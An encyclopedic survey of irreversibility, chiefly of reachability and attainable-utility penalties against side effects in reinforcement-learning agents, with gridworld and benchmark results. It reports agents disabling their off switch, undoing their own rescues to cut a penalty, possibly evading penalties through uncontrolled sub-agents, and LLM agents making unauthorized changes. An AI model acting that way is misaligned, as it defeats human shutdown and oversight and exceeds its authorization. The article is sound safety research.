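# Irreversibility in AI safety, economics and the long-term future

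## What makes a change irreversible

A change is irreversible if nobody can afterwards get back to the earlier state of affairs or reach one as good. Extinction is the usual example, because no known method brings a species back once its last member dies. Deleting the only copy of a file is a smaller one. Irreversibility matters wherever someone has to choose before knowing enough, because a mistake they can correct later usually does less harm than a permanent one.

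Engineers use the idea of irreversibility to keep artificial agents from doing lasting damage. Economists use it to explain why waiting can have a value of its own, and environmental lawyers use it to argue for precaution before the evidence is complete. People who study the long-term future rely heavily on it when they argue that a civilization could fix its course permanently (a "lock-in"). These uses share a word and a rough intuition, but it is less clear whether they share a concept. It is easiest to begin with a setting where the concept has an exact form.

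### States, actions and the chance of getting back

That setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards. An MDP has a set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment. In every state the decision-maker (the "agent") picks an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function scores what the agent does, and a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything about the past that still matters. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

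*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability of state y from state x as the highest probability, across all policies, that an agent starting in x arrives at y after some finite number of steps. A value of 1 means that some policy is sure to get there, and 0 means that no policy ever does. A move from x to y is irreversible when the reachability of x from y is zero. The paper also uses a version of reachability that gives lower values to slower routes.

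Suppose a robot can stand on the left or the right of a room, and a vase on the right is either intact or broken, which makes four states. The robot can move, stay put or, when it stands on the right, break the vase, but it cannot mend it. The table shows the reachability of each state (columns) from each state (rows).

| From | Left, intact | Right, intact | Left, broken | Right, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
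| Left, intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Walking from left to right changes the state but is reversible. Knocking over the vase reduces the number of states the robot can reach from four to two. The robot can get from "intact" to "broken" but not back, and in an MDP irreversibility is only this asymmetry. The table doesn't use the reward function, so it would be the same whether or not anyone cared about the vase.

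An absorbing state is one that an agent cannot leave, whatever action it takes. Neither of the two states with a broken vase is absorbing by itself, since the robot can still move to the other side of the room. Together they form an absorbing set, because the robot can move between them but cannot reach any other state. If the falling vase also jammed the robot's wheels permanently, the robot would be in an absorbing state.

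If the robot also has glue that works three times in ten, and can try as often as it likes, the chance that the vase is whole after n attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. This is about 97% at ten attempts and approaches 1 as n grows. Adding this one action raises the reachability of "intact" from "broken" from 0 to 1, which makes the breakage reversible, although no fixed number of attempts guarantees the repair.

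### Four situations that go by one name

People call a change irreversible in at least four situations, and the zeros in the table cover only the simplest, in which no way back exists. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) call this the categorical sense in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, and their examples include extinction and the total collapse of an ecosystem. Even in this sense, whether a change counts as irreversible depends on which actions are on the list. Some researchers say that they will be able to revive extinct species, and if they manage it, extinction will become reversible, just as breaking the vase does once the robot has glue.

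More often, a change can be undone, but the cost is too high. In a 2017 piece on strategy for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel define the reversibility of a decision as 1 divided by the direct cost of going back. Their example is a white cloth, which anyone can dye black at any time but which takes far more work to make white again. This definition makes reversibility a matter of degree, reaching zero when going back is impossible and the cost is therefore infinite. The direct cost excludes whatever one gives up by going back. For restoring a park that has been built over, it includes demolishing the buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals, but not the lost tax revenue from the businesses that have to go.

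A single cost figure works less well when the recovery itself can go wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that shops for a user. Every step costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Whether adding an item to the cart succeeds or fails, the agent can restore the earlier situation in one step. But if it places an order and the item ships, getting back to a filled cart takes a return, a new search and a new addition, which cost at least 12 in total. The item may also sell out before the agent can add it, which sends the agent back to searching, possibly many times. Assuming that an outcome which stays possible eventually happens, the agent does get back to a filled cart, but no budget covers the worst case. Canonaco and colleagues therefore keep two figures, the lowest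 cost of a successful recovery and the worst-case cost, and only a limit on the second guarantees recovery within a set budget.

Sometimes a change could be reversed at an affordable cost, but those who could reverse it will not. Reachability does not capture this, because it assumes the best policy, which may not be anyone's actual policy. James Miller and Brandon Bestelmeyer, whom Buhr and colleagues quote, list public support alongside cost among the factors that decide whether a damaged ecosystem is reversible. Reversibility also depends on who is acting. Suppose the robot's owner has glue and declines to use it. The owner can still reverse the breakage, but no policy of the robot's leads back, because the owner's habits are part of the robot's environment and are included in the transition probabilities. Likewise, soil erosion can be irreversible for a village that cannot pay to restore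 the soil, but reversible for a government that could pay and does not. Calling a change irreversible therefore requires specifying for whom, and some suspicion seems fair when a party with the means to repair damage calls it irreversible.

Suppose someone accidentally breaks a vase that nobody was attached to and replaces it the same day with an equally good one of the same model. The old state is gone, but most people would not call the accident irreversible, and the definition excludes it through the words "or anything as good". In an MDP, treating the old vase and its replacement as the same state gives the same result.

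People disagree about what counts as an adequate replacement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that when people call the loss of a species or a pristine area irreversible, they often mean that it has no equivalent, because they do not value a species in the way they value money and no sum makes up for it on a common scale. This is a weaker claim than saying the species has infinite value, but it means that no calculation can settle whether a substitute is acceptable, and that two people can agree on every fact about a loss and still disagree on whether it is irreversible.

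### Is every event irreversible?

Sunstein also questions the whole idea of irreversibility, because time runs one way and any act is irreversible if it is defined narrowly enough, by exactly what happens and when. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those hours will not return. Even where divorce is easy, two people who divorce will still have been married for the years before it.

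The robot's world shows how much damage this would do. Put a clock in the snapshot, so that "left, intact, 3:00" and "left, intact, 3:01" are different states. The robot can now never return to any state it has left. Judged by whether the robot can get back to where it was, standing still is as irreversible as smashing the vase, and the label no longer helps anyone tell a careful robot from a careless one. (The two acts still differ in what the robot can reach afterwards, which suggests that "can it return?" may not be the best thing to measure.)

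Much of what people call irreversible is reversible over a long enough period. Ice sheets, for example, grow back on geological timescales.

The political theorist Kai Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, takes up the charge that a notion which applies to every process is empty, and defends a conception that escapes it. Part of the charge probably rests on running different meanings together. The philosopher Neil Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense, and asks of each what it applies to and whether it merely describes or also evaluates. In thermodynamics nearly every large-scale process is irreversible, and the word carries no reproach. A doctor or an economist who calls something irreversible is picking out a few cases from many. It would be a mistake to conclude from the physicist's usage that the doctor's is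 trivial. (Physicists do not have a single usage either, as the title of Uffink's *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* indicates.)

"Irreversible" is shorthand. A complete claim specifies what has to be the same again for a change to count as reversed, along with a time horizon and a limit on cost. For a broken vase, what has to be the same doesn't include the time on the clock, because that doesn't matter to anyone worried about the vase.

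Whether a change counts as irreversible can depend solely on how the state is described. If the robot has a single tube of glue, enough for one repair attempt, the snapshot must also record whether the tube is full, so the four states become eight. After a breakage, the robot has a 0.3 chance of getting an intact vase but no chance of getting back the exact starting state, an intact vase and a full tube, because even a successful repair uses up the glue.

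Doctors disagree about whether deep brain stimulation is reversible. Surgeons implant electrodes that they can later switch off, and supporters cite this reversibility as a reason to prefer the procedure, as a last resort, to operations that destroy brain tissue. Critics answer that some effects may not depend on the current. *No going back?* (Pugh, 2019) distinguishes the senses of "reversible" used in this debate and separates the descriptive part of the claim from the evaluative part. Switching off the current stops the stimulation, but the patient's brain or life may not return to what it was.

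Climate science also defines irreversibility relative to a time scale. Buhr and colleagues set out two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research. In the glossary of its fifth assessment, a disturbed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the system took to reach that state. In the sixth, recovery has to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". If a forest burns in a week and regrows in eighty years, the damage is irreversible under the older definition, read literally, but not under the newer one if the time scale of interest is five centuries. Both definitions count only natural recovery, so they describe what happens if nobody intervenes, whereas reachability is about the best that anyone could do.

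Limits on the cost of reversing a change matter because the more exactly the original state must be restored, the more it costs. Simon Eckerström Liedholm's *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* gives the example of flour spilled on a floor. Most of it comes up easily, but the last particles are much harder to get. Someone who insists on removing every particle will therefore call the spill irreversible, while someone who just wants a clean kitchen will not.

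Researchers seldom spell out what they mean by "irreversible". Sunstein complained in 2008 that the idea "remains poorly defined", and repeated the complaint in *Irreversibility* (2010). Buhr and colleagues later read 996 environmental papers in full and found 91 in which reversibility or irreversibility was important to the argument. Of those 91, 74.7% gave no definition, and 18.7% left the timescale vague or unstated. Giving a definition and a timescale would make the claims checkable but not neutral, because somebody has to decide whose time horizon counts. Two influential papers on climate tipping points distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years, and a change can be irreversible on the first and reversible on the second.

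### Who uses the idea, and for what

People mean different things by "irreversible" depending on the decision they face. Economists who study investment mean sunk costs, money that a firm cannot recover once spent. Advertising is a clear example, and office equipment is a partial one because it resells for less than it cost. These economists want to know how much it is worth paying to keep a choice open until better information arrives. Schubert and Garfinkel have a similar interest when they ask whether a movement should become openly political or grow large, since both steps are easier to take than to undo.

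Lawyers want a test for when a loss should trigger legal protections. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to disclose "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" before a project goes ahead, and a court will not grant a preliminary injunction unless the plaintiff shows a likelihood of irreparable harm. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when whatever can be done is not enough. Irreversibility alone cannot be the test because, as Sunstein points out, losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions.

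Researchers in AI planning want a test that a machine can run before it acts. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should consider asking a human before taking a step if it cannot put an acceptable limit on the effort needed to undo it. Researchers who work on side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal, want a general measure of disruption so that designers don't have to list every kind of damage in advance. This is difficult because some tasks require irreversible acts. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that can cross a room without breaking a vase if it takes a slightly longer path, but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would protect the vase but also prevent the robot from making the omelette. They instead propose subtracting a penalty from the robot's reward that is large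 enough to outweigh the time saved by breaking the vase, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

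## Penalizing an AI agent for closing off future states

A reward that covers only the task gives an agent no reason to avoid damage along the way. AI researchers call this the side-effect problem. It is related to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to write down everything that an action leaves unchanged. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) defines side effects as only those that would remain even if the agent found the best possible policy for its reward, which means they result from a faulty reward rather than the agent's lack of skill.

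To spare the vase without ruling out the omelette, Krakovna and colleagues subtract their penalty from the reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(c; b)

Here c is the current state, b is a baseline state, d measures how far c deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that the robot loses 2 points by going around the vase and earns 50 by making an omelette, and that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as a deviation of 1. If the robot is penalized once for each breakage, any β between 2 and 50 makes it spare the vase and still make the omelette, as the designer wants. The hard part is choosing d and b so that this works for objects nobody thought about beforehand.

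### Measuring what an action closes off

The simplest form of reachability is the best chance of ever getting from state x to state y. A discounted version also takes account of how long the trip lasts:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the agent never reaches y, γᴺ counts as 0. With γ = 0.99, reachability is about 0.90 for a state the agent is sure to reach in ten steps and about 0.37 for one it is sure to reach in a hundred. As γ approaches 1, reachability approaches the probability that the agent ever reaches y, however long that takes.

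An obvious choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability:

UR(c; b) = 1 − R(c; b)

Some methods for safe exploration, in which a learner also trains a "reset policy" for returning to its start, use the same idea. Unreachability has a serious flaw as a penalty. It reaches its maximum of 1 at the first irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra charge. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state and not just the baseline:

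RR(c; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

For each state s, the formula calculates how much less reachable s is from the current state than from the baseline. It counts any gain in reachability as zero, so gains for some states cannot cancel losses for others, and then averages the results over all |S| states.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, put goals in the place of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, takes a set G of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task, and penalizes changes in how well the agent could do on each. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the measure is:

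AU(c; b) = (1/|G|) × Σ over all g in G of |V(b; g) − V(c; g)|

V(c; g) is the most reward the agent could collect from c onwards if g were its goal. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues expect this to protect things that nobody listed, because different goals depend on the same conditions. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the one its designers should have written down. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models this with an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay, which makes the penalty look much like a way of preserving option value.

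Krakovna and colleagues show that both measures are cases of a single formula:

VD(c; b) = Σ over x of w(x) × f(V(b; x) − V(c; x))

In this "value-difference" measure, x runs over sources of value, w(x) is a weight, and f determines how a difference counts. For relative reachability, x runs over states, V(c; x) is the reachability of x from c, each weight is 1/|S|, and f(z) = max(z, 0). For attainable utility, x runs over the auxiliary goals, each weight is 1/|G|, and f(z) = |z|. If there is one goal per state, and each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its state, at most once per episode, and 0 otherwise, then V is reachability and the two measures differ only in f. A designer can choose f freely, so relative reachability could penalize gains as well, and attainable utility could penalize only losses, a choice that matters a great deal for an agent with an off switch.

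### A row of vases

Suppose a room holds n vases, each either intact or broken, and the robot can break any of them but mend none. Ignoring the robot's position, there are 2ⁿ states. Take γ = 1 and let the baseline be the room with every vase intact, from which the robot can reach all 2ⁿ states. After k breakages those k vases stay broken whatever the robot does, while each of the others can still end up either way, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states remain reachable. Relative reachability is the share of states lost:

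RR = (2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 |

Krakovna and colleagues also get 1/2 for breaking one of two vases. They compare the room where only the first vase is broken with the room where only the second is. Two states are reachable from each room, so counting reachable states alone would show no difference between them. Relative reachability gives a deviation of 1/4, because each room rules out a state that the other leaves open.

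Relative reachability does distinguish one broken vase from three, but each breakage adds only half as much to the deviation as the one before, however many vases the room holds. Suppose the robot has a job worth 50 points that requires breaking one vase, and it incurs the penalty once. The job is worth doing only if β is below 100. With β just under 100, the robot will take a detour that loses two points to avoid breaking a second, third, fourth or fifth vase, but not a sixth, because the sixth breakage adds only 1/64 to the deviation and so adds less than two points to the penalty. In a room of a hundred vases, a robot that has already broken five therefore has little reason to spare the other ninety-five.

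The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the room. If a vase can stand intact in any of nine places, and the robot can move it between them at will, the vase has ten possible states instead of two, and the penalty for breaking it is 0.9 instead of 0.5. If a world contains only one house and one match, each is either whole or burnt, and neither can set fire to the other, then burning the match carries the same penalty as burning the house.

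### Compared with what?

The starting state is the natural baseline, and it works well if only the agent changes things. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant to show what can happen when other things change too. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who will eat it if it reaches the end. Eating the dish is an irreversible departure from the starting state, so an agent penalized for every departure from that state has an incentive to take the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

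The inaction baseline, which is the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing since the start, solves this because the customer eats the sushi in that case too. It creates a different problem, called offsetting, when the agent's job is to prevent something. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the intact vase counts as a deviation at every further step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

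Turner and colleagues address this problem with the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing *instead of its last action*. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward. One step later, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so breaking it would be a new deviation.

A one-step comparison misses delayed effects, though. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is what would have happened anyway. The remedy is an inaction rollout: simulate doing nothing from the current state, do the same from the baseline, and compare the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at one later moment. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later moments, replacing V(c; x) in the value-difference formula with:

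(1 − γ) × Σ over k ≥ 0 of γᵏ × V(c after k steps of doing nothing; x)

If the vase breaks after two steps, and nothing becomes unreachable before then, the agent receives γ² times the full penalty as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. With γ = 0.99, that is about 98% of the full penalty.

### What the gridworlds showed

Krakovna and colleagues tested every pairing of measure and baseline in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring and updates them by trial and error. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They used a performance score, hidden from the agent, to record whether it did its task safely.

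Besides the sushi restaurant and the vase on the belt, the tests included a world where a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterward. Either way, the agent can't return to the exact starting state, because even if it pushes the box back, it ends up on a different side of the box from where it started. In a fourth world, an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch. In the table, "decrease-only" means that f ignores gains.

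| Measure and baseline | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Unreachability, inaction | pass | pass only if undiscounted | fail | pass |
| Unreachability, stepwise | pass | pass | fail | not tested |
| Relative reachability, starting state | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction | pass | pass only if undiscounted and decrease-only | pass | fail if decrease-only |
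| Relative reachability, stepwise | pass | pass | pass | not tested |
| Attainable utility, starting state | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, inaction | pass | mixed if decrease-only, otherwise fail | pass | fail if decrease-only |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | pass | pass | pass | not tested |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 with the vase on the belt, but 0 in the box world. So the sushi and belt worlds mainly test whether a penalty causes new bad behavior, and of the first three worlds, only the box world tests whether the penalty prevents damage the agent would otherwise do. Unreachability passes the sushi test only because the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

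For each penalty and world, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. This makes the failures more convincing, since none of the eight values fixed them, but it makes the passes a little less impressive, since a real designer would not have the hidden score.

The off-switch failures come from f. The inaction baseline is a world where the switch has ended the episode and the agent can reach no more states. Disabling the switch leaves the agent with more options than that, so f adds no penalty if it counts only decreases. Penalizing increases as well discourages the agent from disabling the switch, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes people want. The result also depends on how the environment represents shutdown, and does not hold in a different gridworld where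 an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

Turner and colleagues ran their own tests in five gridworlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. Their full method, which penalizes gains and losses against a stepwise baseline and uses a perfect model of the world to look nine steps ahead, passed all five. When the penalty ignored gains, the agent disabled its off switch, and with the inaction baseline it put the rescued vase back. A version without a model also disabled the switch. A one-step comparison finds hardly any difference between disabling the switch and doing nothing, because an agent with some other goal could do nothing for one step and still disable the switch at the next. In their example, the only auxiliary goal is staying switched on. Disabling the switch then counts as a change of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250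 at their setting of γ = 0.996.

With the starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agent always left the switch alone, but Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless the penalty weight was above 1. The weight may explain the difference, because Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default, while Krakovna and colleagues searched for the best value in each world.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

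Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to put these penalties on firmer ground. They start from the thought that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same surroundings. Once the vase is in pieces, the robot can't put flowers in it. So the agent gets a bonus for staying able to do later tasks:

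bonus(c) = β × D(c) × Σ over tasks i of F(i) × V(c; i)

Task i is to reach state i, V(c; i) is the discounted reachability of that state, and F(i) is the chance that task i comes next, assumed equal for all states. D(c) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. A bonus for being able to return to the start is the special case where reaching the starting state is the only possible later task.

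This bonus encourages interference by giving the agent a reason, unrelated to its task, to depart from the default. The paper defines an interference incentive as present when, with the bonus as the only reward, some policy does better from the starting state than the baseline policy. For example, a world might move irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 by default, unless the agent holds it in state 0. Holding it there earns the agent a larger total bonus whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1). With γ = 0.99, this is true even if a later task in state 0 is fifty times less likely than one in state 1. An agent with this bonus would keep food from a diner, because uneaten food leaves more later tasks possible.

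To remove the incentive, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. Both agents try to reach the goal of the later task, and the real agent gets its bonus only once both have reached it. If the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can never reach a state with that sushi in it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

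In a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the slower agent determines the value of each task, which is therefore min(V(c; i), V(b; i)). The relative-reachability penalty for the same state is V(b; i) − min(V(c; i), V(b; i)). The agent can't influence V(b; i), so the bonus and the penalty create the same incentives. The paper proves that in deterministic worlds the agent never gains by interfering, but it doesn't extend the proof to worlds with chance.

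In tests, the exact version of the method with a baseline caused no side effects or interference in any of the four worlds where it could run. In one of them, the agent had to collect two coins among two boxes that it could ruin by pushing them against walls. An agent with no bonus caused two side effects per episode there, and so did an agent with a bonus for reversibility. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the second agent lost its bonus by doing the task and had no remaining incentive to protect the boxes. The exact method ran out of memory in a world with three coins and three boxes. A version that estimated the values with a neural network caused 1.04 side effects per episode in that world, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

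The 2020 method runs its baseline from the start of the episode, although the earlier tests had favored the stepwise version, because a stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. For example, an agent might open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty with rollouts penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. In a baseline that runs from the start, the vase stays intact, so the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door.

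But this baseline also brings back the problem of the agent returning the rescued vase to the belt. According to Lindner and colleagues, the 2020 proposal deals with this by continuing to reward the agent in every state where its task is complete. They object that the agent may then tolerate harm in those states to get the reward, that many tasks have no point of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist shutdown. They would instead use a causal graph to separate the means to a task (the open door) from its consequences (the vase's survival), and let the agent undo only the means. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest resetting the baseline at the start of each limited period of planning. The agent would still close doors behind it, but it would not try to reverse things that people have since come to rely on.

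### Larger worlds

Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. Twenty vases, each either intact or broken, give about a million states and a trillion pairs. Attainable utility needs only one set of value estimates per auxiliary goal, so it was the better candidate for larger worlds.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, which measures side effects separately from reward. Its levels build on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents on four SafeLife tasks with billions of possible states. They measured side effects as damage to green cell patterns, which were not part of the reward. They used only one auxiliary goal, which came from a small neural network trained to compress the agent's view of the world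 into a single number. The table compares their agent with one that used the same learning algorithm (PPO) without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

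The result is encouraging, though a cruder method did better on some tasks. Penalizing every cell that differed from the start caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility method when the task was to remove red cells, and again in the level with more green cells, though it earned less reward. Where cells appeared at random, an agent with this penalty usually earned nothing. The researchers tested the agents on levels used in training, and the attainable utility method doesn't prevent damage during training.

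It is also unclear why a single arbitrary goal was enough. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suspect that wrecking patterns makes most goals harder at once, so almost any goal can stand in for the rest. If so, adding goals should do no harm, yet their results with four and eight goals surprised them, because adding goals in the earlier gridworlds had reduced side effects without hurting performance on the task. They also suggest that the penalty may have sped up learning for reasons unrelated to side effects.

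### Doing nothing, and deciding what matters

All of the inaction baselines assume that an agent can do nothing, but for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a penalty comparing the car's behavior with a crash would not count spilling coffee on the seats. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline has to be a safe policy, which someone must design for each task. The 2020 future-tasks paper argues instead that the baseline only needs to describe what happens by default, because the agent doesn't cause those outcomes and they are not its side effects. That seems right as an account of what a side effect is, but a penalty based on it would not discourage the agent from letting the car crash.

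Rollouts have a related weakness because they assume the agent does nothing after its next action. If the agent is about to jump, the penalty doesn't account for its plan for landing.

In a chaotic world, almost anything the agent does eventually changes the weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent able to predict this in detail would face a large penalty for every action, and would do nothing unless β were too small to prevent real harm. Drawing on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, they suggest comparing probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures, so that disturbances from elsewhere average out. Naiff and Goel likewise want to count only *predictable* impact.

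The objection about value is harder to answer. Relative reachability gives each state the same weight, so the match counts as much as the house. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that has to limit the mass of its waste. This limit may favor a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen, and changing β doesn't help, since it only affects whether the plant runs. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that compares the slight shift it will cause in the planets' orbits with the death of everyone on Earth, and finds that the orbits involve far more mass. These penalties were appealing because nobody would have to write down what people care about, but weights require at least part of that information.

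Choosing the weight β is difficult. Turner and colleagues' gridworld results suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good weights may be so narrow that a single reduction skips it, taking the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. In SafeLife, an agent with a high enough weight stopped moving altogether.

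Finally, these measures concern what the *agent* can still do. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the future-tasks bonus depends on the agent's own ability to complete tasks. A robot that locks everyone else out of a workshop and keeps the key has lost no options. Naiff and Goel discuss how an agent could evade a penalty on gaining ability by building a second agent that it doesn't control and letting that one gain the power. A penalty on *losing* ability does not have this loophole, but it is the kind that let agents disable the off switch.

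### Side effects since 2025

Recent work still subtracts a penalty but mostly no longer bases it on reachability. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalizes only actions estimated to be worse for the environment than doing nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the expected outcome and subtracts β times the rate of harm relative to a reference action. It is intended for choices such as surgery for early-stage patients. Both methods need a separate estimate of harm, which reachability was supposed to make unnecessary.

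In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary goals of attainable utility with scores from any evaluator, including smaller language models. They adjust the penalty weight β after each outcome so that the average rate of bad outcomes settles at a chosen target. This partly solves the problem of choosing β, but the guarantee is less reassuring when a single bad outcome is permanent, because it covers only the average rate.

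For language-model agents that handle email or calendars, nobody can list all the states, and researchers now often define side effects by permission. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change that the user did not authorize, apart from routine bookkeeping. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of 2,211 runs by 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Most of them came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorized change.

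This definition avoids both the baseline problem and the need to compare states, but it measures something other than irreversibility. An unwanted comment on an internal ticket and an email to the wrong outsider are both violations, although only the comment is easy to remove. An authorized deletion is not a violation, even if nobody can recover the file. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), which cites reachability penalties as a forerunner, stays closer to irreversibility. In its test world, every tool is labeled according to whether people can correct its effects later. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. Small models trained there learned to ask before taking destructive actions, but this behavior carried over only partly to tools they had not seen.

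Neither reachability penalties nor permission checks have replaced the other, and reachability penalties still have the advantage in some cases. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on tasks where just reading something can prevent a change they need to make later, and they cannot undo this within the episode. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks only what an agent writes, not what it reads. Relative reachability would count such a read as a loss, because the agent can no longer reach states it could have reached without reading.

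## Exploring without losing the way back

Reachability penalties depend on which states an agent can still reach, and an agent that starts out knowing little about its surroundings has to learn this, normally by trial and error. Many exploration algorithms add a bonus to the reward for actions that the agent has rarely tried, so that it eventually learns what all of them do. The proofs that such algorithms work usually assume that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. For example, a program learning to fly a model helicopter would get the bonus for trying a steep dive, but if the helicopter crashed, the program couldn't explore any further.

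A safety rule that keeps an agent out of a crater may also help it learn more, because an agent stuck at the bottom can only study the crater.

### A minimum chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel turn "keep a way back" into a constraint on policies. The agent has a home state and a belief, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. Suppose that someone recalls it at a random moment T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

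E[chance of reaching home from the state at time T] ≥ δ

E averages over the possible MDPs, the recall time and the random outcomes of actions. With δ = 0.98, an agent that explores until the recall and then heads back expects to get home 98% of the time.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of forbidden actions is not enough, because the danger may depend on how often the agent takes an action. It may be acceptable to cross a weak bridge once, but not to keep crossing it all day. The existence of a way back is not enough either, if the agent doesn't know which of two paths leads home and which leads over a cliff.

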